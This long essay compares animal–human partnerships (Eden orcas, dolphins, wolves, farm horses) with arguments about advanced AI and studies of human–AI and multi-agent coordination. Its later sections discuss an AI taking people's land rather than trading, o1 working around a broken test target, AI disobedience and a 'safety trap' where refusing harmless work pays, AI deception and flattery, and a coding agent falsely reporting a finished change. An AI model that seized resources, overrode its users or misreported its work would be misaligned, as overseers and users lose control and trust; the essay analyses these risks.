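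The orcas arrived each June. They herded a baleen whale, often a humpback or a southern right whale, into the bay, and some of them slapped the water with their tails in front of the whaling station. The crews rowed out by day or night in nine-metre open boats and followed the orcas to the whale. Some orcas tore at its fins and flukes while others threw themselves across its blowhole to stop it breathing. When the whale was exhausted, the men harpooned it and killed it with a lance.

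The whalers then fixed a buoy and an anchor to the carcass and left it for 24 to 48 hours. The orcas ate the lips and tongue, and the whalers came back for the rest. People in Eden called this arrangement the "Law of the Tongue".

The orcas' tail slapping looks more like a signal than the dolphins' dive at Laguna does. A dolphin may dive just to feed, but splashing outside a whaling station helps an orca catch a whale only if the whalers come out. Whalers said the orcas' help let them land a whale with far fewer people and boats, though nobody measured the reduction.

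Letting the orcas feed on the carcass took less generosity than the arrangement's name suggests. Orcas favour the tongue even where no whalers are involved, though some whalers thought these orcas ate only the tongue out of respect for the deal. According to the magazine Atlas Obscura, the carcass sank, and the men pulled it ashore once it had bloated and floated. If the men had to wait for that anyway, they lost little by leaving the orcas to feed.

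### What the sources can establish

The Thaua, a coastal people of the Yuin nation, say that they worked with the orcas long before the whalers came. Steven Holmes, a Thaua custodian who worked with Reeves and colleagues, writes that his people regard orcas as brothers and that Thaua people are reborn as orcas when they die. Holmes's grandmother told a story about a blind man who walked along the beach singing to the orcas, and they followed him and called back.

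Earlier researchers outside the community concluded that the Thaua took only whales that the orcas had left on the beach. Holmes disagrees, and a text from 1904 describes the Thaua singing to encourage orcas to drive whales inshore. By 1904, though, Thaua men had been crewing whaleboats for decades, so that text is weak evidence about the time before 1828. The evidence for an older partnership is mainly oral history, which makes such a partnership plausible but can't show when it began.

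The Thaua contribution to the whaling partnership is better supported. Lynne Thomas, the daughter of a Yuin elder, has said that Thaua crew members insisted on sparing the orcas. The zoologist Danielle Clode, who wrote a book about the case, told Atlas Obscura that without Indigenous crews the Europeans "would have just killed the killer whales" for getting in the way.

Much of the other testimony comes from whaling families, who had reason to favour a good story. The Papers Past archive includes a New Zealand visitor's account in which Miss Davidson, whose father ran the station, pointed out where an orca leapt at the river mouth. The visitors had just told her they had heard a wonderful tale about the orcas, so her reply is hardly independent evidence.

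The Greymouth Evening Star's *ENCOUNTER WITH A WHALE* (1908) describes a hunt that September in which orcas kept a right whale inside a half-circle in Eden's harbour, in full view of a crowd. The orcas held back until a boat had harpooned the whale, then attacked it furiously. The whale broke out and fought its way past two steamers before it died.

This supports the claim that orcas and whalers hunted together, but it is weaker evidence that the orcas summoned the crews. A human lookout had spotted the whale and alerted Captain Davidson with signal fires. The newspaper says the orcas he met on the way had gone to announce the whale, but this is an interpretation of where they were swimming.

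Stories about individual orcas are the least reliable. The best known was a male called Old Tom, whose skeleton is in the local museum. Taranaki Daily News' *KING OF KILLERS* (1930) credits him with over 100 years of service. The museum's list of orcas places him at Eden from the 1870s, and Scientific American's *The Legend of Old Tom and the Gruesome "Law of the Tongue"* puts his service at almost four decades. People may have credited one animal with the work of several.

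The Eden Killer Whale Museum's *Old Tom* treats the wear on the whale's teeth as evidence that he used to tow boats by their ropes. Reeves and colleagues accept that this is possible, but note that feeding could have caused the same wear.

### Why the orcas disappeared

Cram and colleagues date the end of the cooperation to 1926. They think it ended mainly because settlers deliberately killed two orcas, after which the pod left. They also mention falling whale numbers and the spread of petroleum, which reduced demand for whale oil.

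The accounts of the killings give little detail. Atlas Obscura reports that an orca became stranded in 1901 and that, according to legend, a drunk man named J. R. Logan stabbed it. The *Taranaki Daily News* reports that three white men killed a stranded orca with stakes on Aslings Beach, and that Aboriginal people were so angry that the men left the district in fear of their lives. In another version, it was the Thaua who left the whaling station.

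Clode told Atlas Obscura that most of the orcas did not return the following year. But the partnership continued after 1901, since enough orcas to surround a whale took part in the hunt in Eden's harbour seven years later. Eden Killer Whale Museum's *Meet the Killers* lists one group as gone by 1912, and an orca called Hooky as leading the pod until 1926. The museum says nobody knows why the first group left, but assumes it was for lack of whales.

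The whalers' catches fit that explanation. The Davidson family's station reportedly took 10 to 15 whales a season until the early twentieth century, but only two in 1925. A shortage of whales can't explain the whole decline, since the family had also turned to farming and fewer orcas remained. Still, orcas that relied on baleen whales would have had much less reason to come.

Both 2022 reviews cite Clode's book, *Killers in Eden*, for the killings, but the publisher's summary of the book links the orcas' slow disappearance to the decline in baleen whales. Clode told Atlas Obscura that whaling off the coast had probably reduced the orcas' prey, but did not rule out a reaction to the death, since orcas sometimes leave a place where one of them has died.

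The orcas may have died instead of leaving. The *Taranaki Daily News* reports a belief that Norwegian whalers at Jervis Bay, further north, had killed some of them. To look for living relatives, Reeves and colleagues extracted DNA from Old Tom's tooth and jaw and compared it with samples from orcas around the world. The closest match was with New Zealand orcas, but the team found no clear descendants of his group. Old Tom's DNA was badly degraded and many populations remain unsampled, so this is only modest evidence that the group died out, and it can't show whether they starved or were killed by whalers.

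In a 1998 interview, Logan's daughter, Margaret Brooks, described how her father and another whaler brought in a whale without leaving Old Tom his share, and how the orca pulled on the line and lost some teeth. When Old Tom died in 1930, he had a dental abscess and an empty stomach. Brooks was speaking about 70 years after the event, but her account is more believable because it reflects badly on her own father.

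The quarrel came too late to explain the end of the partnership, because almost all the other orcas had already gone. But it shows how an old custom can lose its practical basis. Men in rowing boats had to leave a dead whale where it was, but Logan had a motor yacht and could tow the carcass home without leaving the orcas their share. By one account, he feared that a storm would carry it off.

The whalers probably lost many of their partners in the killing of 1901, and the shortage of whales then made it unlikely that the partners' numbers would recover. The records are too poor to show how much each contributed.

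### The dolphins of Moreton Bay

Further north, in Moreton Bay, people fished with Indo-Pacific bottlenose dolphins until about 1930. They reportedly used sounds to call the dolphins, which drove fish towards the shore. According to an 1856 account, fishers at Amity Point gave the dolphins fish from the ends of their spears. Giving dolphins fish this way is rare or unknown at other dolphin sites, where the animals catch their own share.

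Van der Wal and colleagues report that the partnership ended after European settlers deliberately killed a dolphin. Both 2022 reviews take this from the same 2002 study, so their agreement does not make the account more certain. People may also remember one shocking death better than a gradual loss of fish or fishers, which would make killings seem to have ended more partnerships than they did.

But one death could plausibly do this much damage, since dolphins learn the habit from one another. In Torres, in southern Brazil, illegal fishing killed one of only two dolphins that occasionally worked with fishers. Any other dolphins that saw what happened would also have had good reason to avoid people.

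### Whether people hunted with wolves

The claim that people hunted with wolves combines two ideas that need different evidence. One is that Indigenous peoples in North America did so in the past few centuries. The other is that people did so many thousands of years ago, before there were dogs.

Indigenous accounts mainly concern the more recent period. In some, people learned from wolves how to drive prey over small cliffs or into ravines and deep snow, then hunted this way alongside the wolves. The hunters left a share of the meat for the wolves, and some people seem to have continued to do so after the joint hunts ended. Scientists can no longer observe these hunts because settlers persecuted the wolves and forced the communities to assimilate. The accounts are good evidence of close relations with wolves, but are less clear on whether the wolves adjusted to the hunters or the hunters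 simply followed the wolves.

For the earlier period, the hypothesis is that wolves ran down mammoths and other large prey for people to kill, which would have spared people the chase and wolves the danger of making the kill. Cram and colleagues find this compatible with the Indigenous accounts and with early skeletal changes in wolves that were becoming domesticated. However, the skeletal changes can at most show that wolves lived close to people, not that the two hunted together.

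A rival explanation is that wolves came to human camps to scavenge around 12,000 years ago, and that cooperation and domestication followed. Critics reply that wolves rarely scavenge and that people at the time may not have produced enough waste to attract them. Wolves may also have been domesticated about six separate times, in which case both explanations could be right in different places. It remains reasonable to hypothesize that humans and wolves hunted together before dogs existed, but there is no direct evidence for it.

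The end of the partnership between wolves and Indigenous hunters is better documented than its beginning. It ended in the nineteenth century, when settlers on the Great Plains killed the wolves and the bison, and killed or drove out the people who had hunted there. Wolf numbers have since partly recovered, but wolves now fear people, and Indigenous hunters are not allowed to hunt in the national parks.

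### Working horses and the tractor

Horses were never free partners, since people bred and owned them. They are still the clearest case of a machine replacing an animal, because the US government counted them every year. The Department of Agriculture's figures for horses and mules on farms, in round numbers, are:

| Year | Horses and mules on US farms |
|---|---|
| 1915 | 26.5 million |
| 1930 | 19 million |
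| 1940 | 14.5 million |
| 1950 | 7.8 million |
| 1960 | 3.1 million |

The total was close to its peak in 1915 and had fallen by 88% by 1960. It excludes horses in towns, which cars and lorries were also replacing.

Tractors took over horses' work one job at a time. The early ones could pull a plough but were too clumsy to weed between rows of growing corn or cotton, so many farmers bought a tractor and kept some of their horses. Lighter tractors that could do both jobs went on sale in the 1920s. Horses also had to be fed whether or not they were working, and around 1915 growing their feed took up roughly a quarter of the country's harvested cropland.

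Many of the unwanted animals went to slaughter, often for pet food. Others worked until they died, and their owners did not replace them. The totals don't separate the two groups. If a farm horse lived for about 20 years, an end to all breeding would have reduced the herd by around 5% a year. The actual decline averaged 2.2% a year up to 1930, so a drop in breeding could account for all of it. In the 1950s it was almost 9% a year, which suggests that owners were also selling or killing animals early, although the herd was old by then and more horses would have been dying anyway.

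The number of horses later recovered because people wanted them for riding, even though tractors had made them uneconomic for pulling ploughs. The American Horse Council, an industry group, estimated that the United States had about 9 million horses in 2005 and about 7 million in 2017, mostly for recreation, showing and racing. These estimates include horses kept off farms, so they exaggerate the recovery since 1960.

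### Four causes, and whether better communication would have helped

Killing a partner is most damaging when the survivors can leave and only a few animals have the skill. At Twofold Bay, the important communication was between people. Thaua crewmen had persuaded the whalers to spare the orcas, and this worked for decades, but a few men on a beach could undo this by killing one. A shared language with the orcas might have helped afterwards by letting the whalers explain that those men had acted alone, but the orcas would still have needed some reason to believe them.

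Better communication can't replace a shared resource that has run out. Even if Eden's whalers and orcas had understood each other perfectly, whaling fleets elsewhere would still have taken the whales. Talks with those fleets might have helped, but only if the fleets had agreed to take fewer. The collapse forecast at Laguna would also begin with overfishing of mullet, which the dolphins and beach fishers can't prevent by coordinating better.

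Rifles, exploding harpoons and motorboats reduced people's need for wolves, orcas and dolphins, as tractors did for horses. Better communication can delay the end of such a partnership by making the animal more useful, though it would not have removed the need to feed a horse all winter. In the earlier bargaining example, the partners separate once the stronger could get more than 90 without the other. If better coordination raised their joint output from 100 to 110, they would stay together until the stronger could get more than 100 that way. A substitute that kept improving would still end the partnership.

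Communication between generations, rather than between species, could help most where knowledge is no longer passed on. In many parts of Africa, honeyguides still offer to lead people who have forgotten how to follow. An elder or a good written record could teach these people. Van der Wal and colleagues think that a partnership with honeyguides or dolphins might be revived if it ended only one or two generations ago, or if people nearby still practise it. No one can write down what the dolphins know, so that knowledge has to survive in living dolphins.

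Sometimes people lose the skill because someone has moved them away from the animals. In parts of Africa, conservation authorities ended honey-hunting with honeyguides by keeping people out of national parks. Development in the Brazilian town of Tramandaí pushed fishing families to the outskirts, far from the places where they had fished with dolphins. In such cases, both partners may have been willing and able to continue, but doing so would have required persuading officials and developers.

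## The argument from animals to AI

After the tractor arrived, farm horses could pull a plough as well as before, but their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed. In debates about advanced AI, people often argue over whether human workers are in the same position. Others say that a very powerful AI would have no more reason to trade with people than people have to trade with ants.

### Why people don't trade with ants

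Grace (2023), in the essay *We Don't Trade with Ants*, took this comparison literally and disputed the usual assumption behind it, that ants have nothing people want, or nothing people couldn't just take. Grace argues that ants could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, carry glue to a crack inside a wall, or just stay out of kitchens. People could get almost none of this by force, because they can kill ants but can't make them do these jobs.

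Ants would also work cheaply. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so sugar for a million of them would cost around $3 a day, and Grace guesses that $5 would draw them away from foraging for themselves. A colony of meat ants takes weeks to strip a carcass. If it takes three weeks to strip one weighing 1.5 kilograms, it moves about 70 grams a day, probably more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. A colony could therefore clean that floor for about $5 a day, while a human cleaner charges around $35 an hour. These guesses are somewhat inconsistent, since a colony that needed 2 kilograms of food a day could hardly live on 70 grams of meat, but a smaller colony would cost less to feed.

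Grace argues that even if ants could do a lot for little in return, people couldn't hire them, because people can't tell ants what they want done or that they would reward it. AI systems can talk to people, so this barrier won't apply to them. Grace also argues that trade needs only a few shared concepts, so it could work even if an AI's ideas were as far beyond people as people's ideas are beyond ants. For example, people could achieve a lot just by being able to tell ants "go over there and we won't kill you".

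This conclusion rules out one barrier to trade, but there may be others. Grace concedes that people may eventually be less useful to AI than talking ants could be to people. Ants can do many things that people can't, whereas AI may eventually do everything that people can. AI could become very powerful before then, so people might remain useful for some niche tasks for a while.

The animal evidence supports Grace's claim that two partners need few concepts to cooperate. But partnerships between species are rare, which suggests that poor communication is not usually the main obstacle. In a list of jobs for ants, Grace mentions that farmers have used them against pests since about AD 400. The farmers didn't have to explain the job, because the ants already attacked other insects.

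### Ownership, promises and substitutes

People can communicate fairly easily with dogs and horses, yet they own both instead of trading with them, which is a serious objection to Grace. A guide dog learns far more human signals than a honeyguide does, but unlike the honeyguide, which can fly away, it has nowhere else to go.

Ownership probably explains the good communication more than communication explains the ownership, since people can breed and train only animals they control. So the comparison shows that understanding people gives an animal little protection, not that it makes the animal worse off. Similarly, enslaved people could talk to their owners, who still took their labour by force.

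Grace's defenders can answer that communication with dogs is poor where it matters. An owner might be willing to give a dog treats in exchange for not eating rubbish on walks, but can't explain the offer. A shared language would make that deal possible, but the dog would still have no outside option, so the owner would still set the terms of everything else.

Another objection is that ants lack the mental capacity to trade as well as the means to discuss it. A colony that left the house in return for honey might be back within a week. Grace acknowledges that an ant may lack the memory and stable identity to keep a commitment it made five minutes ago.

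How much this matters depends on the exchange. Captive coral trout needed only two days to learn which of two model eels was the better partner. An animal can learn this way when the reward comes soon after the work and the animal can leave a bad partner. An exchange in which one side works now and the other rewards it the next year requires much more than this kind of learning, and none of the wild partnerships depends on one.

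People can make promises and write them down, so they are better placed than ants to cooperate with a more capable partner. But an AI might want a commitment from everybody, which no one can give on everybody's behalf. If one person in a hundred would sabotage its machines, the AI would gain from dealing with people only if the other 99 contributed more than the saboteur destroyed. At Twofold Bay, a few men likewise broke the peace that others had kept with the orcas.

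Substitutes are a harder problem, because even a partner that talks and keeps its promises can be replaced by something more efficient. Critics of Grace argue that technology could use fewer resources to do anything a person can do. Many of the animal cases fit this pattern. Some of the Boran, for example, replaced honeyguides with beehives.

Some animals still do work that people have tried to automate. Cohen, Grimm and colleagues (2025), in *Birds of a Different Feather Flock Together*, report that dogs still screen for suspicious odours partly because machines that could do it cost too much to deploy and maintain. They also say that even the most advanced robots can't fully replace a guide dog. A substitute has to do the whole job at a lower cost, which can take decades to achieve. But these dogs are evidence only that replacement has been delayed. The critics' claim is plausible as a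 statement about the limits of technology, though it gives no date.

Grace points out that even an unskilled creature can be worth paying to get out of the way. Humans could still be paid for this after losing every job, but they would not be paid much. The stronger side would pay no more than it would cost to remove them by force, and it might refuse to pay at all if payment encouraged others to get in the way, just as honey in the garden could easily attract more ants.

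### What comparative advantage promises

David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage gives economists a reason to expect trade even when one partner is better at everything. Both partners can gain if each concentrates on the work for which it gives up the least other output.

Suppose an AI can make 100 units of good A or 100 units of good B in a day, and a person can make one unit of A or five of B. The AI is 100 times better at making A but only 20 times better at making B. To make five units of B, the AI must give up five of A, while the person gives up only one. If the AI trades two units of A for the person's five of B, it keeps three more units of A than if it had made the B itself, and the person ends the day with two units of A instead of the one they could have made alone.

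Any price between one and five units of A would leave both better off. The surplus is four units, so an equal split would set the price at three. The law shows that this surplus exists but doesn't determine how it is divided.

Now suppose the AI could make ten more units of B a day if it took the person's land. The AI makes both goods equally fast, so we can count all its gains in the same units.

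| What the AI does | AI's gain per day | What the person has |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the person alone | 0 | 1 of A or 5 of B |
| Swaps 2 of A for 5 of B | 3 | 2 of A |
| Takes the land | 10 | Nothing |

The AI gains more than three times as much by taking the land as by making the swap. Even if it gave the person the least they would accept, trade would bring it only four units. But land can be hard to seize and hold. If doing so used up more than seven units a day, the AI would do better to trade, so people's ability to resist affects the outcome as much as their ability to work.

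In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky (2024) uses this kind of reasoning against people who expect AI to leave Earth alone because the solar system is large. He accepts Ricardo's arithmetic, and gives an example in which a country that is worse at making both hot dogs and buns still saves five hours of labour in 50 by trading. But the arithmetic assumes that everyone's labour continues to exist. A horse's work may be worth less than the hay it eats, and to Europeans, Native Americans' labour was not necessarily worth more than their land.

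The same applies to sunlight. Earth receives less than half a billionth of the sun's light, equivalent to about $77 of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault doesn't hand out $77 just because he can afford it. Nor would he pay $77 for a biscuit, however much he wanted one, if he could buy it for less elsewhere. To keep their sunlight through trade, people would have to use it to make something a superintelligence valued more than whatever it could make with the same light.

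Yudkowsky's conclusion applies only to an AI that doesn't care about people. An AI that cared even slightly could easily give up such a small share. But one that didn't care might withhold even something worthless to it if withholding it brought an advantage, as the Hadza do with wax.

The argument also assumes that at least one AI would keep pursuing more resources. Yudkowsky's example is a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The software that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so o1 found a way to start it and get the answer from it. This is good evidence that o1 persisted at a task it was given, but weak evidence that an AI would want all the sunlight it could get. Yudkowsky adds that companies will keep training more persistent systems because they are more profitable, which is a better reason to expect AIs to become more persistent.

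One objection is that horses are a bad illustration because comparative advantage never applied to them. Ricardo compared trade with what each side could get alone, so the promise of mutual gain assumes that either side can refuse. In his example, England and Portugal trade cloth and wine. If England had conquered Portugal, England's ruler would still have benefited from giving each population the work it did relatively well, but the Portuguese might have gained nothing. Farmers who bought a tractor and kept horses for weeding likewise assigned work to animals that could not refuse it.

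This corrects Yudkowsky's example more than his conclusion. On both accounts, comparative advantage protects only those who keep control of themselves and their land. Honeyguides and wild dolphins still have some of that control because they can feed themselves and leave, but farm horses had lost it long before tractors replaced them.

### Tabarrok's case that people are unlike horses

Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, accepts that machines replaced horses but thinks people will keep earning good wages, partly because AI is an imperfect substitute for human labour. Two workers are perfect substitutes only if one can replace the other at the same rate in every task. Engines were perfect substitutes for horses in Tabarrok's account, because they were about 100 times better at everything. An AI that did the work of 1,000 software engineers but only two economists would be an imperfect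 substitute for people. Giving some of the economics to people would free the AI for software, so people would produce more as the number of AIs grew. Labour economists find that even workers with and without degrees are imperfect substitutes, and Tabarrok expects people and AI to differ more than those two groups do.

The history of farming casts some doubt on this argument. Horses and early tractors were also imperfect substitutes, but this only delayed the horses' replacement until a better tractor could do the work they still did. Tabarrok recognises a similar danger for people, and says the argument could fail if robots improved greatly while AI's intelligence stagnated.

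People could also earn too little to live on even if they are imperfect substitutes for AI. In the earlier example, the AI would pay at most five units of A for a day's work. If food and housing cost six, a person without land or savings couldn't survive on the wage. Tabarrok concedes that producing more doesn't guarantee higher pay, because the prices of what people make could fall faster than their output rises.

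Another difference is that people, unlike horses, can use new technology such as tractors. Food prices have fallen a long way, but farmers still make a living because machines let each of them produce far more. The animal cases are consistent with this, since people were always the ones who adopted the nets, rifles and engines. But this ability helps workers only while machines need operators, and AI might not need them.

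Tabarrok's last point is that people own the AI systems, so they will receive the extra income and can spend it on things other people make or do, such as restaurant service, health care and handmade goods. People spent the income from mechanised farming mostly on things horses couldn't provide. Tabarrok worries that AI could invent something, such as status goods in a virtual world, so desirable that people would spend most of the extra income on it.

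This may be the most important of the three differences, but it depends on people staying in control. It has little bearing on an AI that controls its own resources, the case that concerns Yudkowsky. Ownership of AI may also be uneven, and people who own none would depend on the tastes of those who do, as American horses came to depend on people's tastes once people kept them mainly to ride for pleasure.

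### Animals as models for AI teammates

Engineers and psychologists also compare AI with animals, but they usually put the machine in the animal's place. Phillips, Ososky and colleagues (2012), in *Human-Animal Teams As An Analog For Future Human-Robot Teams*, described abilities in human–animal teams that could guide robot design. Phillips and others revisited the idea in 2016 with more attention to trust. Billings, Schaefer and colleagues (2012), in *Human-Animal Trust as an Analog for Human-Robot Trust*, turned to animals because experiments with real robots were expensive and difficult to run.

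Lum (2023), in *Human-Animal Teaming as a Model for Human-AI-Robot Teaming*, compares robots to animals because neither can pass on information in ordinary language, and both have limited knowledge that works differently from a person's. Another reason is that people expect less of an animal than of a human colleague, so they may be less frustrated when it fails.

The point about language is out of date, because some AI systems now converse fluently. The point about expectations is also doubtful, because people can expect too much of an animal, as Clever Hans's questioners did. Someone with the same habit could trust a machine too much.

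Jarrahi and Ahalt (2024), in *What Human-Horse Interactions may Teach us About Effective Human-AI Interactions*, compare a person using AI to a rider. The rider learns to predict the horse and to read signs such as its ear movements, and the horse may react to a danger the rider hasn't noticed. Jarrahi and Ahalt recommend "taming" AI, which means reducing its harmful effects before relying on it, and then "habituating" it to conditions outside the laboratory. The reins stand for the limits people set, and the rider keeps final authority and responsibility.

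This is sensible advice for someone using a system that is good at analysing data and poor at strategy, as Jarrahi and Ahalt take AI to be. They don't explain how the person would stay in control if the AI became the better planner. They also present the horse as a partner that complements people instead of replacing them, but don't mention that engines later replaced horses.

Cohen and colleagues study teams that include an animal, a person and a machine. In one of their examples, a guide dog stops and a camera with image-recognition software tells the handler why. The dog and handler already work together without this explanation, but it would help the handler tell a justified refusal from a mistake.

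Cohen and colleagues decide who should do what by considering each member's abilities, how well it interacts with the others, how easily the team could replace it, how expendable it is, and how much training and upkeep it needs. This is a practical checklist for a dog, but a more capable AI could also use it to decide whether to keep people on the team. Nothing on the list would count in favour of a person who had become expensive and easy to replace. Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave the legal and ethical questions to others.

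The guide dog is the most useful of these models for people who work with a more capable partner, because the handler sees less than the dog but chooses the destination. Researchers working on AI that refuses unsafe commands try to preserve this arrangement. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* sets out five steps for such a system: hold standing aims such as keeping the user safe, understand the immediate command, infer the user's plan, check the plan against the standing aims and the command, and resolve any conflict. A guide dog can refuse only when it reaches the kerb, but a guide robot could, for example, accept a safe turn, foresee that the route led to a dangerous crossing, and propose another route.

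The agents in *R-HTN* (2026) also change the plan, rather than only refusing, when a user's command would break one of their standing directives. They follow the directive while still trying to do what the user wanted.

A system that can judge when to disobey can also disobey for bad reasons. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* describes a problem called a safety trap. The follower gains a point each time it blocks a harmful command and loses one for blocking a harmless command, but gets nothing when the leader reaches the goal, so it scores best in a place with no route to the goal and a steady supply of harmful commands to block. In the model, the leader can avoid the trap by insisting on steps towards the goal whenever any are available. This works because the leader can recognise those steps and the follower can only obey or refuse. An AI that also advised on the route would have more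 opportunities to lead the person into a trap.

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* extends the idea of refusal to AI systems with increasing autonomy. At the highest level, an AI would disobey by rejecting its whole mission. The article recommends starting with systems whose aims fully match those of their users, and keeping ultimate control with human designers. Guide dogs roughly meet both conditions, so they are a much less useful model for an AI with different aims.

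### Where the comparison breaks down

Grace's argument relies on people sharing a language with AI, as they don't with animals. People can ask an AI what it wants, agree on terms in advance and explain a mistake afterwards, none of which Eden's whalers could do with the orcas. But a stronger party can also use language to persuade a weaker one to give up a good position. Native Americans negotiated and signed treaties with settlers, and still lost most of their land.

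The possibility of deception mostly disadvantages people. A honey-hunter soon finds out whether the bird was right, but people might not be able to check an AI's advice for years, and a system with different aims could exploit that delay. An AI can also mislead people unintentionally, as Clever Hans did. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* cites a version of ChatGPT that became excessively agreeable, after which OpenAI added tests for flattery.

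Such tests are more useful for AI because an AI can be copied. Each guide dog has to be trained separately, and one dog's reliability is little evidence of another's. People can test one copy of an AI thousands of times and apply what they learn to the rest, though any flaw they miss will be in every copy. Copying could also make replacement much faster than it was for horses. Manufacturers had to build each tractor, and American farms took decades to give up most of their horses. A company could put an AI to work in a new job wherever it had enough computing power.

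Comparative advantage still holds when an AI can copy itself. Each copy has to give up five of A to make five of B, so the swap with the person still saves the AI something. But more copies need more land and electricity, which makes whatever people own more valuable to the AI. In the earlier example, the person's land might be worth ten of B a day because it could power a tenth of another copy.

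The AI's speed adds to the problem. The swap saves it 3% of a day's work, or about 43 minutes. If explaining the job and checking the result took longer than that, the AI would do better to make the goods itself. Speed also makes supervision harder, because a fast system can do a lot before a person notices that something is wrong. But a fast partner can also warn people in time, as a guide dog does when it sees a car.

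The largest difference in people's favour is that they design and train AI, even if they end up as the weaker party. Horses never had a chance to shape farmers' values. Yudkowsky agrees that it would matter a great deal if an AI cared about people, but doubts that anyone knows how to use machine learning to make it care. Dogs offer some hope, because selection probably made them more deferential to people. But that selection happened over thousands of years, and training can teach a detection dog to follow its handler instead of the scent. Only a few companies train the most capable AI systems, so most people would work with a partner that someone else had shaped.

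Law also favours people for now. Unlike animals, people can own property and sue. The law generally treats AI systems as property, so their earnings go to human owners, as Tabarrok's argument requires. Legislators could also reserve some jobs for people. It is less clear who should be responsible when an AI overrides an instruction and someone gets hurt. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* cites legal scholars who want new rules for this, not copies of the rules for humans. Legal rights help a weaker party only if someone can enforce them against the stronger one. It also matters who makes the rules, as honey-hunters found when conservation authorities shut them out of national parks.

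## Studies of people working with AI systems

The arguments about ants and horses mostly concern AI systems that do not exist yet. But people already work with systems that are better than they are at many tasks. Researchers have begun to measure how much information the person and the system need to exchange, what the person still contributes and who gets the gains.

### Working with an unfamiliar partner

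A young honeyguide has made no agreement with the first honey-hunter it meets. AI researchers call the equivalent problem zero-shot coordination, in which an agent has to work well straight away with a partner it has never met.

The standard training method, self-play, prepares agents badly for working with unfamiliar partners. An agent practises with copies of itself, and the copies settle on whatever conventions work, which may be as arbitrary as the choice between two honey-hunting calls. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, give an example from Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and score by delivering dishes. They trained several agents separately and put each in the same spot, holding an onion just below a pot. Some tended to move left and others to go up to the pot. Either habit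 works with a partner that has adapted to it, but agents adapted to different habits get in each other's way.

In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues found that agents trained by self-play, with copies of themselves as partners, did much worse at the cooking game Overcooked with people than with each other. Later researchers trained each agent with a varied group of partners, including half-trained agents to stand in for beginners. Zhang and colleagues also varied the kitchens, and trained their agent to predict what would happen next, which requires some idea of what the partner will do. They recruited 73 people online to play with six kinds of agent in two kitchens. The new agent scored highest, although it had never practised in either kitchen, and players rated it more adaptable and less frustrating than the others.

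*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), which describes another training method, reports that agents generally scored lower with people than with other agents, because the people varied in how well they knew the game.

The best recent results between AI systems came without a special training method. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked general-purpose models to write programs that could play a newer version of Overcooked with unknown partners. Each model had two hours and could test its program only against itself. The researchers then paired programs from separate runs. In one kitchen, where partners have to establish a convention during the game, agents trained by ordinary self-play averaged 145 points with themselves and −81 with separately trained partners. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 174 with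 themselves and 172 with programs from separate runs.

These programs had not played together before, but the models that wrote them may have made the same choices because they had learned from much of the same text. Chirra and colleagues have some evidence that the models were not just remembering solutions. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six standard kitchens, yet its programs beat all the earlier methods in them, and the models' programs also worked together in two kitchens that the researchers had just designed. Neither result rules out more general shared habits, which a human partner might not have. No people played in these tests, and the researchers warn against treating them as evidence of safe or effective coordination with humans.

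The models also had to be aiming to cooperate with strangers, because greater ability alone did not make them better at it. When the researchers asked only for the highest score with an identical partner, the more capable models wrote programs that did better with their own copies but lost more with a stranger.

Explaining signals in language beforehand can help partners a great deal, though honey-hunters have no way to do this with a bird. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and can give each other only a few hints. Many human players agree before the game on what the hints will mean. Chirra and colleagues paired their programs with a bot that follows one such set of conventions. Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 14.9 points out of 25 with the bot. After the model had read a description of the conventions, they averaged 20.3, close to the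 21.1 that the bot scores with a copy of itself.

### Why two coding agents did worse than one

Agents that can talk throughout a job may still coordinate badly. In *CooperBench* (January 2026), Khatua, Zhu and colleagues tested pairs of AI agents on 652 programming tasks based on 12 open-source software libraries. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same code. The features were compatible but involved overlapping parts of the code. The agents worked on separate machines and could not see each other's changes, but they could message each other in ordinary language at any time. The researchers then merged the changes, and a pair succeeded only if the combined code passed the tests for both features.

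Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as a single agent adding both features alone. On a subset of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30% with four.

Being able to send messages did not significantly affect whether the agents succeeded. They used up to a fifth of their actions to communicate, and this reduced clashes in which both edited the same lines. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, such clashes occurred 29% of the time, compared with 52% otherwise. But it is easier to agree on who will edit which lines than on what the code should do. One pair successfully divided up the lines but still failed because the agents never discussed which values their code should use.

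Khatua and colleagues read 50 of the failed attempts to find out why they failed. They attributed 42% to wrong expectations, where one agent explained what it was doing and the other acted as if it had not. Another 32% came from commitments that an agent broke or its partner could not check. For example, one agent reported finishing a change that was missing from the merged code. Only 26% were failures of communication itself, such as leaving a direct question unanswered. The percentages are rough because they depend on the researchers' judgement of 50 cases, but they suggest that more messages would not have prevented most of the failures.

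Fishers at Laguna mishandle about three in ten of the dolphins' cues, but they can see the dolphins move. They also never have to decide whether to believe a dolphin, because it cannot promise anything. The coding agents, by contrast, had to rely on what their partners told them.

The comparison with a single agent is demanding, because that agent knows everything about both features. Khatua and colleagues contrast their result with human teams, which usually gain from extra members, but their experiments included only AI agents. They also measured success but not speed, and two agents that fail more often might still be useful if they finish much sooner.

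Some of the tasks were also faulty. In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) excluded 183 of the 652 as broken, so the original success rates may be too low, although broken tasks would have affected single agents too. On 47 of the remaining tasks, all attempted with Claude Opus 4.6, a single agent succeeded 26 times, an ordinary pair 13 times, and a pair working under software-enforced shared rules 28 times. The difference between 26 and 28 could easily be chance, but with the rules, the pair did about as well as the single agent.

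Poor teamwork is therefore not a fixed limit of AI agents. Chirra and colleagues note that about 10,000 agents worked together on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. But in *CoCoBench* (2026), a set of planning tasks for teams of simulated robots, average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four. Messages generally helped, but only partly made up for the lack of a shared view of the situation.

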